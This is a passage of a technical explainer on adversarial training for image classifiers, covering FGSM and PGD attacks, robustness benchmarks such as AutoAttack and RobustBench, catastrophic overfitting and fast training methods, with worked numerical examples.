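# Adversarial training: how networks are trained on attack examples, and when more of them stops helping

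## Adversarial examples, perturbation limits and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, its developers slightly alter ordinary training inputs so that the current version of the model tends to get them wrong, then train it to give the right answers anyway. An input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, partly because the size of a change is fairly easy to measure when the input is a grid of pixels.

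### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, and gives a score to each class, such as cat, truck or airplane. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The scores also depend on a large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. A network's capacity is how complicated a function it can represent. Researchers usually vary capacity by making the network wider or deeper, or by giving it more weights.

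The trainer adjusts the weights using the loss, a measure of how badly the classifier is doing on a given image. The usual loss, cross-entropy, turns the classifier's scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. It is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the image, with the weights held fixed. It then has one slope per pixel value, which shows whether making that pixel brighter would raise or lower the loss. An attacker who can compute this gradient knows which way to push every pixel. Adversarial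 training uses the image gradient to build the attack, then uses the weight gradient to learn from it.

Training data are the images used to set the model's weights. One full pass through them is an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs. Validation data are images held back from training and used for choices such as when to stop. Test data are kept out of all these choices and used to estimate how the finished model will do on new images. An error rate means little unless the reader knows which set it comes from, especially under attack, where a model can do far better on its training images than on new ones.

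### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested an assumption that most people in computer vision would have shared, that a network that classifies an image correctly should also correctly classify anything almost identical to it. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel in the valid range from 0 to 1. The exact problem is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, adjusting the weighting until they found a small change that worked. The method was slow because the whole search had to be repeated for each new image.

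The attack succeeded on every image tested, for all the networks studied. Changes too faint to see made AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, output "ostrich" for a random selection of pictures it had classified correctly.

Two comparisons showed that this was more than ordinary sensitivity to noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. The examples also fooled other networks, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Digits altered to fool one network caused a 20.3% error rate in another of a different size, while larger random noise caused the second network no errors.

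### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

Consider a purely linear score, in which the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results: w·x. An attacker may add a change η to the image, but no pixel may move by more than ε. The new score is

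w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then raises the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the total increase is ε × m × n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute weight.

A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784. If m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, an average pixel moves the score by only 0.0125, but all 784 together move it by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic function, a shift of 9.8 can raise its confidence in a class from 0.7% to 99.3%.

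Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because the changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. If every weight in the example has a magnitude of exactly 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the typical shift is about 0.35, or 28 times smaller than the attacker's. The gap widens as images grow, because the attacker's shift rises in proportion to the number of pixels, while the shift from noise rises only with the square root of that number. This accounts for the finding that networks tolerate heavy noise but fail on faint adversarial changes.

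Goodfellow and colleagues first tested the idea on a linear model, a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. They then tried the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that treats a deep network as if it were linear around the image. At the same ε of 0.25, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This suggests that deep networks are not highly nonlinear close to ordinary images, because such a simple attack should have mostly failed if they were.

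That is good evidence that linearity makes attacks easy, but linearity may not be the root cause. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed the problem to the data, from which networks learn patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can destroy. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) accepts that linearity enables gradient-based attacks, but attributes the vulnerability to which input directions are sensitive. It explains those directions by superposition, the packing of more features into a network's internal representation than it has dimensions to keep apart. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also favour superposition, but write that the field still has no consensus. The arithmetic above holds under any of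 these explanations.

### Perturbation limits and the standard datasets

Any classifier will fail if the attacker may replace the image altogether, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what they know about the classifier. Researchers usually assume the worst case, called the white-box setting, in which the attacker has the complete network, including its weights. The perturbation limit, ε, caps the size of the change.

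The size of a perturbation is commonly measured in two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows small changes to many pixel values or larger changes to a few. On small colour photographs the usual limits are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and each allows some perturbations that the other forbids. The ℓ2 limit lets an attacker change one pixel value by half the full brightness range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Changing all 3,072 values of such an image by 8/255 is within the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

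Three datasets recur throughout the research. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested models on them at the limits that have become customary:

| Dataset | Content | Numbers per image | Usual ℓ∞ limit | Share of brightness range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | grey handwritten digits | 784 | 0.3 | 30% |
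| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs in 10 classes | 3,072 | 8/255 | 3.1% |
| ImageNet | larger colour photographs in 1,000 classes | 150,528 (at the common size) | 4/255 | 1.6% |

The fractions have a denominator of 255 because an ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so 1/255 is the smallest possible step and 8/255 is eight steps. All these limits are chosen so that no permitted change should alter the correct label. The limit for MNIST can be much larger because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, and a person can still read the digit after every pixel has shifted a good deal. This also makes MNIST a poor guide to the other two, since it is much easier for a method to work on near-binary digits.

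### Clean error, adversarial error and why the second is a lower bound

Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong. Adversarial error is the share it gets wrong when a specified attack may alter each input within the perturbation limit. Papers more often report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus adversarial error. Because the attacker may also leave an input unchanged, mistakes on unaltered inputs count towards both error rates.

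In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean test error of 5.22% and an adversarial test error of 100% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Croce and Hein measured the network that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which set the pattern for modern adversarial training. Its clean test error was 12.86% and its adversarial test error 55.96%. It was much more robust than the ordinary network, but made more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary images.

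Ideally, we would measure the worst case, which is the share of images for which at least one permitted change fools the model. Nobody can try every change, and computing this share exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. An attack instead searches for a change that works. If it succeeds, the altered image proves that the model can be fooled. If it fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it. The measured adversarial error is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case error, and a better attack can only raise it.

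For some models, a mathematical proof gives an upper bound on the adversarial test error. The strongest MNIST model Croce and Hein tested had an error of 6.04% under their attacks, and its developers had proved that no attack within the perturbation limit could raise the error above 6.68%. The true worst-case error is therefore between those two figures. Most models have no such proof, so only the lower bound from attacks is available.

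The bound can be very loose. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in many small steps, fails when the gradient gives it no direction to follow, a problem known as gradient masking. Croce and Hein traced one case to rounding. The network's scores were so large that the probability of the correct class came out as almost exactly 1, and the computed gradient was zero for nearly every pixel. When they divided all the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's answers, the attack began to work, showing that the network was less robust than it had seemed.

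### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take such accidents, and the choices of whoever runs the test, out of the measurement. It is a fixed set of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, cutting it by half when progress stalls
- the same method with a different loss, one that does not depend on the scale of the scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
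- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradient at all, so that masking cannot stop it

The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. The attack settings are the same for every model, so researchers cannot tune the test to favour their own defence, even by mistake.

Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models (models that always give the same answer to the same input) from recently published papers on defences. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. For one MNIST defence, robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. In the one exception, the results differed by 0.03 points, and the original paper had used an attack that needed far more computation. Some of the original papers had tested on only part of the test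 set, which could explain a small difference but is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 points.

The losses were uneven. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, while several newer defences that had reported better figures ended up well below it. Nearly all of the most robust models in the comparison were variations on adversarial training.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They accept only models that AutoAttack is likely to evaluate reliably, so they exclude models that have zero gradients, give random answers or run their own optimisation before answering. They also invite outsiders to design attacks against particular entries, and they list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

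One entry shows why that invitation is needed. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%, and most of the drop beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved came from the random search. That is suspicious because an attack with less information should not do better. Croce and colleagues reran the random search from 30 starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when it detects this pattern.

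According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the leaderboard held 186 adversarially trained models by 2026. Of these, 98 are evaluated on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, where the best reaches 75.28% robust accuracy. The others are spread over CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, ImageNet, and CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The leaderboard has no MNIST track, so MNIST figures depend on the attack each paper used. They call for some caution, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was enough on its own to lower robust accuracy below the published figure for all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested.

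## How the attack examples are generated

To make an attack example, the trainer takes an image x with its correct label y, holds the network's weights fixed, and looks for a change δ within the perturbation limit that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible.

Every training step updates the network's weights, so a change to an image that fooled the network in one epoch may not fool it in the next. The trainer therefore needs new attack examples throughout. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so training on all of them for 100 epochs takes five million attacks. There is little time to search for each one, so trainers approximate the worst permitted change. Much of the research concerns how rough this approximation can be before training goes wrong.

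### One step: FGSM

FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" replaces each pixel's slope with +1 or −1. Its steepness does not matter because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, and the attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel less than the limit allows.

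In this example, a linear classifier takes two pixels as input and outputs +1 if the score w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weights are w = (1, 2), the input is x = (0.8, 0.2), the correct label is +1 and ε is 0.5. The pixel values are brightness relative to an average, so they may be negative.

- The score is 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2, so the classifier is right.
- The loss, log(1 + e^(−1.2)), is 0.26. It rises as the score falls, so its gradient points away from w. It is about (−0.23, −0.46), and its signs are (−1, −1).
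- FGSM subtracts 0.5 from both pixels, which gives (0.3, −0.3).
- The new score is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. The classifier now answers −1, and the loss has risen to 0.85.

No other permitted change would lower the score further. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, FGSM is exact for a linear classifier like this one. In a deep network, the slopes change as the image changes, so the direction that looks best at the start of the step may be a poor one by the end.

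The best step is different under an ℓ2 limit, which restricts the total length of the change. The attacker follows the gradient itself, which moves the second pixel twice as far as the first. With a limit of 0.5, the score in the example falls by 1.12, to 0.08, so the classifier is still correct, but only barely.

### Several steps: PGD

PGD recomputes the gradient before each of its small steps. Mądry and colleagues used the following settings on CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 255:

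1. Start at random: set each entry of δ to a random number between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the altered image x + δ.
3. Take a signed step: δ ← δ + 2 × sign(g).
4. Project: bring any entry of δ above 8 back to 8, and any entry below −8 back to −8.
5. Return to line 2 until seven steps are complete.

Suppose one entry of δ starts at 3 and its slope is always positive. The entry moves to 5, then 7, then 9. The projection brings it back to 8, and it stays there. Seven steps of 2 cover 14 brightness levels, almost the full width of the permitted range, so the starting point hardly restricts where the attack can end. If the slope changes sign along the way, the entry reverses direction, which a single step cannot do. On the two-pixel classifier, PGD would end where FGSM does, because the slopes of a linear score never change sign.

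Mądry and colleagues used one random start per image. They saw no benefit in using more, because each image gets a new start the next time it comes up in training.

### Is PGD good enough?

PGD raises the loss until it reaches a local maximum, a point from which no small move raises it further. There might be a far higher maximum elsewhere within the limit, in which case the network would be training on attacks much weaker than the strongest one. To look for one, Mądry and colleagues took five evaluation images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

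The runs ended at many different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points within the limit, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles to each other. Yet their losses were very similar, with no outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the latter's losses were much lower. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

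The experiment does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher losses, as the researchers acknowledged. Even 100,000 starting points are very few in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a narrow peak could lie between them. The result is also weak evidence about attacks that use no gradients, or about networks whose gradients are misleading. And two examples with similar losses can still differ in whether the network classifies them correctly. The finished CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under 20 steps. Still, the conjecture has held up fairly well for this network, which lost only three points under AutoAttack.

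### Why random noise is no substitute

Random noise would take much less computation, since it needs no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it as a control in 2014, training digit classifiers on noisy images and then attacking them with FGSM at ε = 0.25. An ordinary network had an adversarial error of 89.4%. Training on noise made almost no difference: the error was 86.2% when the noise randomly added or subtracted the full ε at each pixel, and 90.4% when it was drawn evenly between −ε and ε. Training on FGSM examples lowered the error to 17.9%.

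The two-pixel classifier shows why. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.5 at random, the score changes by −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 or +1.5, each with equal probability. Only the −1.5 change produces a wrong answer, and the two positive changes make the image easier to classify. With 784 pixels, the chance that noise moves every pixel in the harmful direction is 1 in 2^784. The pixels' effects mostly cancel out, so the network trains on images that are hardly more difficult than the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a search among the noisy images for the few that are hard.

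The control, training with random signs, did not improve robust accuracy on ImageNet either. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a robust accuracy of 32.7% with this training and 36.7% without it, both under FGSM at a limit of 16/255.

### How one-step attacks fail in training

FGSM is clearly better than noise, but a network can do well on FGSM examples without becoming robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples, and it classified altered validation images more accurately than unaltered ones, even though an attack should never make the task easier. It classified 88.7% of images correctly when FGSM had altered them at a limit of 8/255, compared with 76.6% of unaltered images.

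Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to choose its change, and a single step leaves a regular pattern that the network can learn to recognise. In the two-pixel example, every image labelled +1 has 0.5 subtracted from both pixels and every image labelled −1 has 0.5 added, so the change alone reveals the label. The effect disappeared when they used an attack that ignores the correct label and steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are less predictable.

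Preventing the leak did not make the network robust. After training on the least-likely-class attack, the network classified about 74% of images correctly under that same attack at a limit of 8/255. Under a version of the attack that takes many small steps, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained how this can happen. The loss on one-step examples may be low because the network resists every permitted change, or because the loss curves so sharply around each image that a single gradient points the wrong way and the attack produces a weak example. The second case is called gradient masking. Training itself can cause it, because training only measures the loss on the examples the attack produces and so rewards both outcomes equally.

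The adversarially trained ImageNet network showed clear signs of gradient masking. A one-step attack with full access to the network caused a 26.6% error rate on test images, but examples made on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. The masked gradients also produced weaker attacks on other networks. Examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled an undefended one 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples made on an ordinary network of the same design.

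To fix this, they added attack examples made on other networks, whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken the examples. This helped considerably against attackers who cannot see the weights, and one of their networks won the first round of a 2017 competition on such attacks. But it does not solve the white-box problem. Mądry and colleagues noted that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

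### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also set in suddenly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a CIFAR-10 network during FGSM training with a perturbation limit of 8/255. For about 23 epochs, the loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack was nearly as strong as the multi-step one. Then, within an epoch, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while test accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

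Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, had named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy under PGD collapses even on the training data, whereas in robust overfitting it declines on test data while adversarial error on the training data keeps falling. Anyone who tests only with FGSM will think the network has improved.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. One step along the starting gradient then gives almost no information about where the loss is high.

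Even a network with only one layer of four filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified faint noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, the cosine recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks, so the collapse may be simpler in this small network than in deep ones.

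### Free and fast adversarial training

Despite these failures, researchers kept returning to one-step attacks because PGD was so slow. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, saves time by computing the gradients for the image and the weights in one backward pass and updating both at once. It trains on the same batch several times in a row, often eight, so that the attack can build up, and cuts the number of epochs by the same factor.

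Wong and colleagues suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack began from a nonzero perturbation, so they gave FGSM a random start. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with FGSM from the unaltered image gave a robust accuracy of 0.00% under PGD. A random start raised this to 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. With a step of 16/255, robust accuracy collapsed again.

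They reported training a network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, while the original PGD code needed about 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a different network, a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer epochs, and lower-precision arithmetic, rather than from the attack. With the same improvements, seven-step PGD and free training each reached 45% in about 17 minutes.

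Wong and colleagues' claim that their method is as effective as PGD also depends on which PGD results are used for comparison. Their method matched the figures in earlier papers, but PGD with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%, more than four points higher. They did show that the robustness was real on small MNIST networks, where exact verification is possible. They proved that no change within a limit of 0.1 could fool the FGSM-trained network on 96.8% of images, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

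Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps because, when followed by clipping, it makes the average change shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Wong and colleagues had thought that training examples need to cover the whole permitted region, whereas plain FGSM only produces changes at its corners. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD to use only corners, robust accuracy barely moved, from 50.48% to 50.64%. They also cut plain FGSM's step from 8/255 to 7/255 and stopped training before any collapse, and it did almost as well as FGSM with a random start, at 45.35% against 45.60%. This is strong evidence that the benefit does not come from randomness. It also suggests that a random start only postpones collapse, and FGSM with a random start did collapse once the limit reached 10/255.

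### Newer repairs

*SORA* (2026) groups the fixes for collapse into random starts, adaptive step sizes and regularisation (adding a penalty to the loss). Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which penalises differences between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. It prevented collapse even with perturbations of 16/255, but made FGSM training about three times slower. One adaptive method, from 2025, sets the step size for each image by comparing its starting noise with the direction of the gradient. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attributed the collapse mainly to images for which the network has little confidence in the correct class, and scaled the size of each perturbation to that confidence.

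The number of explanations has grown too. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network responds to a planted pattern, called a trigger, instead of the image's content. On this view, the one-step perturbation has become the trigger, an idea similar to the one behind label leaking.

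Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined why training does not correct catastrophic overfitting once it appears. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% on validation images, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Robust accuracy for a running average of the weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

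Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way, but robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Because the training loss hardly changes in that direction, it does little to push the optimiser back. Robust accuracy measured with a weak three-step attack was 86% after the collapse, so a few attack steps are not enough to detect the collapse.

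The proposed repair is to replace the weights with their running average whenever robust accuracy on validation data drops by more than a set amount. This reset fails with plain FGSM because the running average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combined it with penalties that keep the network's scores on clean and attacked images close together. With the penalties but no reset, training collapsed in half of the CIFAR-10 runs. When the reset was added, no run collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%.

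That is about as good as PGD, according to figures from Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*. They trained the same network for 100 epochs with each of more than twenty methods and allowed no extra data. They kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, so even plain FGSM gets credit for its state before a collapse. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

| Training method | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
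|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| NuAT, which penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD. On CIFAR-10, they surpass it only when PGD is used without weight averaging, which the fast methods all had. When PGD has it too, NuAT is 0.4 points behind but takes well under half the time. That is still a good trade-off, and much better than what was available in 2020.

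### The cost and benefit of more attack steps

Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one such pass per batch, FGSM training needs two, and seven-step PGD needs eight. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, timed 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 with two graphics processors. Training took 1.2 hours with no attack, 2.9 hours with one step and 9.1 hours with seven. The ratios were similar on a subset of ImageNet, where ordinary training took 17.7 hours. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used 53 machines, each with its own graphics processor, to run PGD training on the whole of ImageNet.

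Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the extra steps improve robustness. They trained five networks with each method on CIFAR-10, without early stopping, and tested them with a strong PGD attack of 50 steps and 10 restarts. The compute figures below count passes through the network, except for GradAlign's, which is based on its threefold slowdown.

| Training attack | Cost relative to ordinary training | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
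|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | about 2 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | about 2 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | about 6 | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | about 3 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | about 11 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, returns diminish quickly. Two steps gain about three points over one step with a random start, and the next eight add only 1.6 points while nearly quadrupling the computation. At 16/255 the extra steps matter far more. Two-step training averaged 9.92%, but results varied widely between runs and some collapsed, while ten-step training stayed stable and did best. This fits the linearity explanation, since a single gradient is less reliable over a longer distance.

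Goodwin and colleagues saw a similar pattern with ℓ2 limits. Networks trained with one step had higher robust accuracy against small perturbations, and those trained with seven steps did better against large ones.

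## How the network is trained on the attack examples

Once the attack has altered the images, the trainer uses them to update the weights. Mądry and colleagues wrote the attack and the update as a single problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that make the worst-case loss low on average. Statisticians have studied such min-max problems since Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s.

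The goal in the formula does not depend on any particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no permitted change can fool the network on that image. But PGD can miss the worst change, so a low training loss does not guarantee that none will fool it.

### The training loop

1. Draw a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack every image in the batch, for example with seven steps of PGD.
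3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the altered images as constants, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Discard the altered images and return to line 1 with the next batch.

Without line 2, this is ordinary training. The procedure discards the altered images, even though they take a lot of computation to make, because they soon become less effective as attacks when the network changes.

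The two-pixel classifier from the previous section shows how training on a stored attack example can fail. With weights (1, 2), FGSM turned the image (0.8, 0.2) into (0.3, −0.3), which scored −0.3. Suppose the trainer stores that altered image and trains on nothing else. Every update raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount. By the time the weights reach (6, −3), the stored image scores 2.7 and the loss is only 0.07, so training appears to have worked. But the second weight is now negative, so an attacker would raise the second pixel instead of lowering it. The new attack produces (0.3, 0.7), which scores 6 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −0.3, the same as the first attack, so the classifier is as vulnerable as it was before training.

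Fresh examples prevent this, because the attack would switch to (0.3, 0.7) as soon as the second weight turned negative, and the next update would push that weight back up. The second weight would hover around zero while the first kept growing. This is the right outcome because an attacker can move the second pixel from 0.2 to −0.3 but can't make the first pixel negative.

An adversarially trained network can withstand attack examples made against another network and still be vulnerable to examples made against itself. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 86.0% on images that seven-step PGD had altered to fool an ordinarily trained copy, but 50.0% when the same attack targeted the network itself. A trainer who made all the attack examples before adversarial training began would have only the first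 kind.

### Danskin's theorem

The update in line 4 of the loop does not account for how the worst change to each image shifts when the weights do. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this in 2014. The sign function in FGSM has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient carries no information about how the attack will respond to new weights. They tried smoother attacks whose response could be included in the gradient, but these regularised the network much less, perhaps because the examples were easier to classify.

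Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, explains why the omission is usually harmless. The loss can be pictured as a landscape over all the permitted changes to one image, with the worst change at the highest peak. A small change to the weights raises or lowers the ground and shifts the peak sideways. No small sideways move from a peak gains height, so the shift makes almost no difference, and only the change in height at the old peak matters. The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary gradient at the worst-case image, with that image held fixed, which is what line 4 computes.

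It is easy to check on the two-pixel classifier. The lowest score an attacker can force is

0.8w₁ + 0.2w₂ − 0.5(|w₁| + |w₂|).

At weights (1, 2), this rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in w₁ and falls by 0.3 for each unit increase in w₂. These slopes are the pixel values of the attacked image, (0.3, −0.3).

The theorem assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the weights and that the attack finds an exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither assumption holds here. Deep networks contain units with kinks, such as ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires the attack to find an exact maximum. If the attack returns a different point, the computed gradient can be zero even though changing the weights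 could still lower the worst-case loss, and training stalls.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that even an update based on the exact worst-case example can increase the worst-case loss, because a different example may be the worst one afterwards. This happens to the two-pixel classifier at weights (3, 0), where the second pixel has no effect on the score and the images (0.3, −0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) are equally bad. A step along either image increases the worst-case loss, while a step along a 70:30 mixture of the two, which is (0.3, 0), reduces it. Danskin's Descent Direction, a method from 2023, combines the gradients from several attack examples to find such mixtures. Ordinary training still works in this small example, because the attack keeps switching between the two images and the errors mostly cancel.

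The theorem makes the update reasonable but doesn't prove that it works, and the remaining evidence is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. That is fairly weak evidence, because they measured the loss with the same attack that produced the training examples, and the loss under FGSM can also stay low during catastrophic overfitting. The stronger evidence is that their CIFAR-10 network lost only a few points under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly concludes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that training does seem to give good robustness, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

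### Three training objectives

Goodfellow and colleagues did not train on attacked images alone. They gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x_adv, y)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave equal weight to the losses on clean and attack examples. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not try other weights. They were interested in ordinary accuracy as well as robustness. On MNIST, training with the mixed loss reduced one network's error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%.

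Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean half, as the min-max problem requires, and made the examples with PGD:

L(x_adv, y)

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" set the standard in 2017. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, its network classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which ran PGD for 100 steps from 20 starting points. After ordinary training, the same architecture classified only 6.4% correctly under FGSM, a weaker, one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, the figures were 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, a result the paper called "still far from satisfactory".

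CIFAR-10 also showed a cost. The same network reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, so adversarial training had raised its clean test error from 4.8% to 12.7%. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, set out to control this cost. They began by splitting adversarial error into two parts:

adversarial error = clean error + boundary error

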